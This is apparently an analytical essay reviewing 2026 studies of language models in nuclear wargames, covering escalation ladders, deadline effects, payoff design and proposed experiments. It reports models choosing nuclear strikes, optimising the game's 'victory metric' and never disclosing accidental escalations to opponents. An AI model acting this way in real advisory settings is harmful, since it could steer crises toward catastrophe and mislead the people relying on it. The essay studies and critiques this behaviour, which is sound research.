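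All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of the scenario about an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times because of a rule that simulates accidents. Under this rule, any nuclear-level action, even an announcement, has a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on population centres.

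Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended. The prompts suggested that it might tell its opponent, but no model ever did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

The ladder also has eight concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating action they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of all choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

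The rules offer a simpler explanation. Territory is zero-sum, so no compromise lets both sides gain, and a player that concedes falls further below its opponent on the ladder and loses more territory. Conceding could help only if it led the opponent to hold back later, so even a player with no aversion to giving in would have little reason to concede. The scoring also doesn't count deaths, much as the earlier rewards left out a penalty.

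### Attack or wait

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game and changed one feature at a time. In each period, copies of the same model choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The payoffs have the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma. From best to worst, a player's outcomes are attacking alone, nobody attacking, both sides attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing.

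Every game stopped after ten periods if nobody had attacked, but the players knew this in only one version. The other versions were a baseline with two players, a game with three players, and a two-player game with public messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models, for a total of 320 games. The table shows how many ended in war:

| Model | Baseline | Three players | Ten known periods | Messages |
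|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Telling the players that the game would last ten periods led to war in every game. Three of the models were already fighting most of the time, so their war rates could rise only a little. Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline, accounted for 20 of the 28 additional wars.

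In the version with ten known periods, 60 of the 80 wars began in period 1 and only one began in period 10. The three models other than Claude Sonnet played exactly 60 games in this version, so perhaps they attacked at once while Claude Sonnet waited for a while. This is only a guess, because Chupilkin doesn't break down the timing by model.

Individual players were more aggressive in the three-player games, where about 62% of them attacked, compared with about 49% in the baseline. The result for three players therefore doesn't seem to come only from having more players who could start a war.

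When players could send messages, the number of wars that began in period 1 fell from 51 to 33, which accounts for the entire reduction in wars. Chupilkin credits messages with building trust and reciprocity, but nobody had read a message when these wars began. Players choose their first action and write their first message at the same time, and the other side can read that message only in the next period. Players may have been more patient because they expected to talk later, or the mention of messages may have made the prompt seem friendlier. Messages may also have helped keep the peace after period 1, but almost no wars began later, even in the baseline.

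### What the prompt doesn't say about payoffs

Chupilkin gave the players a ranking of the outcomes without numerical payoffs, to keep them from doing arithmetic on arbitrary values. The published baseline prompt also omits whether payoffs add up over the periods. The equilibrium depends on both missing details.

Suppose only the final outcome counts, a lone attacker gets the best possible result, and a player who waits risks getting the worst. Attacking immediately is then the best choice whatever the other player does, whether or not the players know when the game will end. Nobody can punish an attacker later, because the attack ends the game.

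Now suppose the payoffs add up across periods, with 5 for attacking alone, 3 for peace, 1 for mutual attack and 0 for being attacked. A player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and gives up all future payoffs. If another period always follows with probability *γ*, lasting peace has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − *γ*). This is at least 5 when *γ* is at least 0.4, so peace can then be an equilibrium.

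When both players know the game lasts ten periods, backward induction leads them to attack in the first period. Both will attack in period 10 and get 1. In period 9, waiting is therefore worth 3 + 1 = 4 against a peaceful opponent, while attacking is worth 5.

However, this unravelling depends on the size of the payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ranking is the same, but waiting in period 9 is worth 3 + 2 = 5 and attacking only 4. Peace until period 9 is now an equilibrium, even though both players know when the game will end. Immediate war is also an equilibrium, since a player who expects an attack does better by attacking.

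The models seem to have filled in the missing information differently. Claude Sonnet's baseline notes describe peace as an "ongoing stream" of good outcomes, which only makes sense if payoffs accumulate. GPT-5's argument was that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff. These different readings may explain some of the gap between their baseline war rates, 0% for Claude Sonnet and 95% for GPT-5.

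Still, the known ending clearly changed Claude Sonnet's behaviour. About 27% of the players' notes in that version used the backward-induction argument, compared with 1% in the baseline. The experiment shows that models can apply the argument and act on it, but it doesn't show that war was the only rational outcome of the game.

### Two effects of an ending

A deadline can encourage aggression because players have no later rounds to consider, as in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. This affects both players equally, regardless of who has more points. It is also the only effect a deadline can have in Chupilkin's game, where nobody is ahead until someone attacks.

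A deadline can also make the current position final, which matters mostly to the side that is losing. Suppose a state is behind in a contest where winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a nuclear catastrophe is worth −1. A nuclear strike would win the contest with probability 0.6 and cause a catastrophe otherwise, so it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With many turns left, the state has a 40% chance of winning by ordinary means, so waiting is worth 0.4 and it waits. On the last turn, waiting means certain defeat and is worth 0, so it strikes. The side in the lead has no reason to gamble, because it wins if nothing changes.

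GPT-5.2's reasoning on the last turn of a game over the mining concession fits this second effect. The model was behind, chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. Before striking, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and that a nuclear strike "could invite retaliation", so its reasoning did not assume the strike would go unpunished.

Claude did something similar in one of the open-ended games. On turn 40, the last possible turn, it described its position as "catastrophic" and threatened the opponent's cities, although it had publicly signalled only a forward deployment of nuclear weapons. It won that game too. So even a model whose average behaviour hardly changed with a deadline may gamble when it is about to lose.

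These gambles made sense under the simulation's rules, which let one turn of extreme escalation reverse a large deficit. When Claude played against itself, one side was almost 4 points behind on turn 5 and won outright on turn 7.

Last-minute gambles can't explain everything, though, because half of the deadline games ended more than two turns before the deadline. Payne also doesn't report final-turn choices separately for leading and trailing sides. Escalation by trailing sides alone would suggest fear of a final defeat, while equal escalation by leading sides would be better explained by the lack of future turns.

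The two effects call for different remedies. A later penalty from a third party could help when nobody can retaliate after the end. If the problem is a final defeat, a designer can let the loser keep part of the prize. If the losing side in the example above keeps 30%, waiting on the last turn is worth 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 from a nuclear strike, so it no longer gambles. Payne's mining scenario combines a deadline with a prize that goes entirely to one side, which makes the incentive to gamble especially strong.

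### Objectives or training text?

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats, resolve and credibility, and few authors have written about how to end a limited nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public statements, because deterrence depends on it, while the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

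This is plausible, which is all Panda and Reddie claim. They acknowledge that nobody can say with much certainty how models weigh such influences. Training text alone also can't explain why the same model behaves differently in different games. With the same training text, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without going beyond nuclear signalling, but launched tactical strikes when it faced a deadline.

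League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the objectives instead. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. They ran three versions:

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | Nuclear demonstrations, but no war |
| Red also has new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
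| Red's goal is to resolve the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons used |

An explicit goal led to war, while more weapons did not. The goal also ruled out most compromises, because a settlement on Red's terms can't also be on Blue's. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Their players also described their moves freely, whereas Payne's picked from a menu, and they don't know which difference mattered.

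Giving players a menu of moves could affect their choices a good deal. Of the 30 options on Payne's ladder, 21 are forms of escalation, and 10 of those involve nuclear weapons. Players who choose from this list see the nuclear options every turn, while players who write their own moves have to think of them unprompted.

The prompts in Payne's open-ended games warn that a state that backs down will lose its allies or its standing, so these players had something like a goal too, although neither side was told to win territory by a certain date. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling. The scenario text was the same, so the models themselves must make some difference.

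These explanations are compatible. A model may learn how to escalate from its training text, do so only when its goal seems to require it, and choose nuclear weapons sooner when they are listed as an option. Human-feedback training may also matter. Panda and Reddie credit Payne with the idea that such training makes models more likely to escalate, but Payne hypothesizes that it restrained GPT-5.2 until a deadline overcame that restraint.

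### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose testing one fixed version of a model in one scenario over a few hundred games. Players would either set their own goals or receive them, and either choose moves from a menu or write their own. The games need to cover every combination, because a goal might lead to nuclear use only when the menu offers that option.

An experiment that also varied the deadline and the model would cover the rest of the dispute. Two kinds of goal, two ways of moving, games with and without a deadline, and four models make 32 combinations, or 640 games at 20 games each. If nuclear weapons are used in about half of the games, the experiment could measure the average effect of a goal to within about 8 percentage points. It could measure how much that effect depends on the menu only to within about 16 points.

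The scenario would have to stay the same apart from the feature being tested. The deadline, for example, should be added in a single sentence that introduces no new threats or prizes. Another set of games could start with one side ahead and vary whether the winner takes everything, which would separate the two effects of an ending.

Moves that players write themselves are harder to score. Judges would need to grade them without knowing which version of the game they came from. The moves may also vary a lot between identical runs, which would increase the number of games needed. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) examines this variation.

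Researchers could test Panda and Reddie's explanation based on training text by training one copy of an open model on writing about de-escalation and another on an equal amount of unrelated text. If the first copy escalated less in the same crises, the explanation would have much stronger support. Comparing different models wouldn't test it, because the major models were probably all trained on much the same strategic literature.

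### What these games can be used for

Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would mainly provide evidence about language models. Panda and Reddie describe wargames as a method for studying human judgement and consider it a mistake to treat games between models as a substitute. Models don't have the careers, loyalties or fears that shape how officials behave in a crisis. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal little about how people would fight a war, but think models are worth studying as decision-makers because governments are likely to rely on their advice.

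Running more games doesn't make the results more realistic. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time. To detect the bias, researchers need something outside the model to compare it with, but there is no record of leaders fighting a nuclear war against each other. Historical crises are an imperfect substitute because models may reproduce accounts from their training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

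Matlin (2026) gives the most critical assessment in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*. A year earlier, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Shall We Play a Game?* that language models were rapidly approaching human experts in strategic planning. The newer paper covers open-ended wargames in which models can also act as referees. A model then influences both what a player attempts and what results, so its rulings can escalate a crisis even if the players are cautious. Matlin calls this "escalation-through-adjudication" and lists four other ways such games can fail: decision laundering, opaque rulings, the collapse of separate roles, and a lack of strategic imagination.

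Payne's simulation avoids a biased referee by using fixed formulas, but the formulas have their own biases, such as the rule that escalation gains territory. The models' notes also show that they were reasoning about a game. GPT-5.2 justified its strikes on turn 19 partly by saying it was losing on "the only victory metric". Real leaders have no such metric, and they have to live with the consequences after a crisis ends.

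Matlin argues that no wargame involving language models should inform military planning, policy or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe for that particular use, which others can audit. Until then, the games should serve as stress tests for models that might influence decisions. Failing such a test indicates a problem worth investigating, but passing is much less informative. For example, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have concluded that it was the most restrained of the three models.
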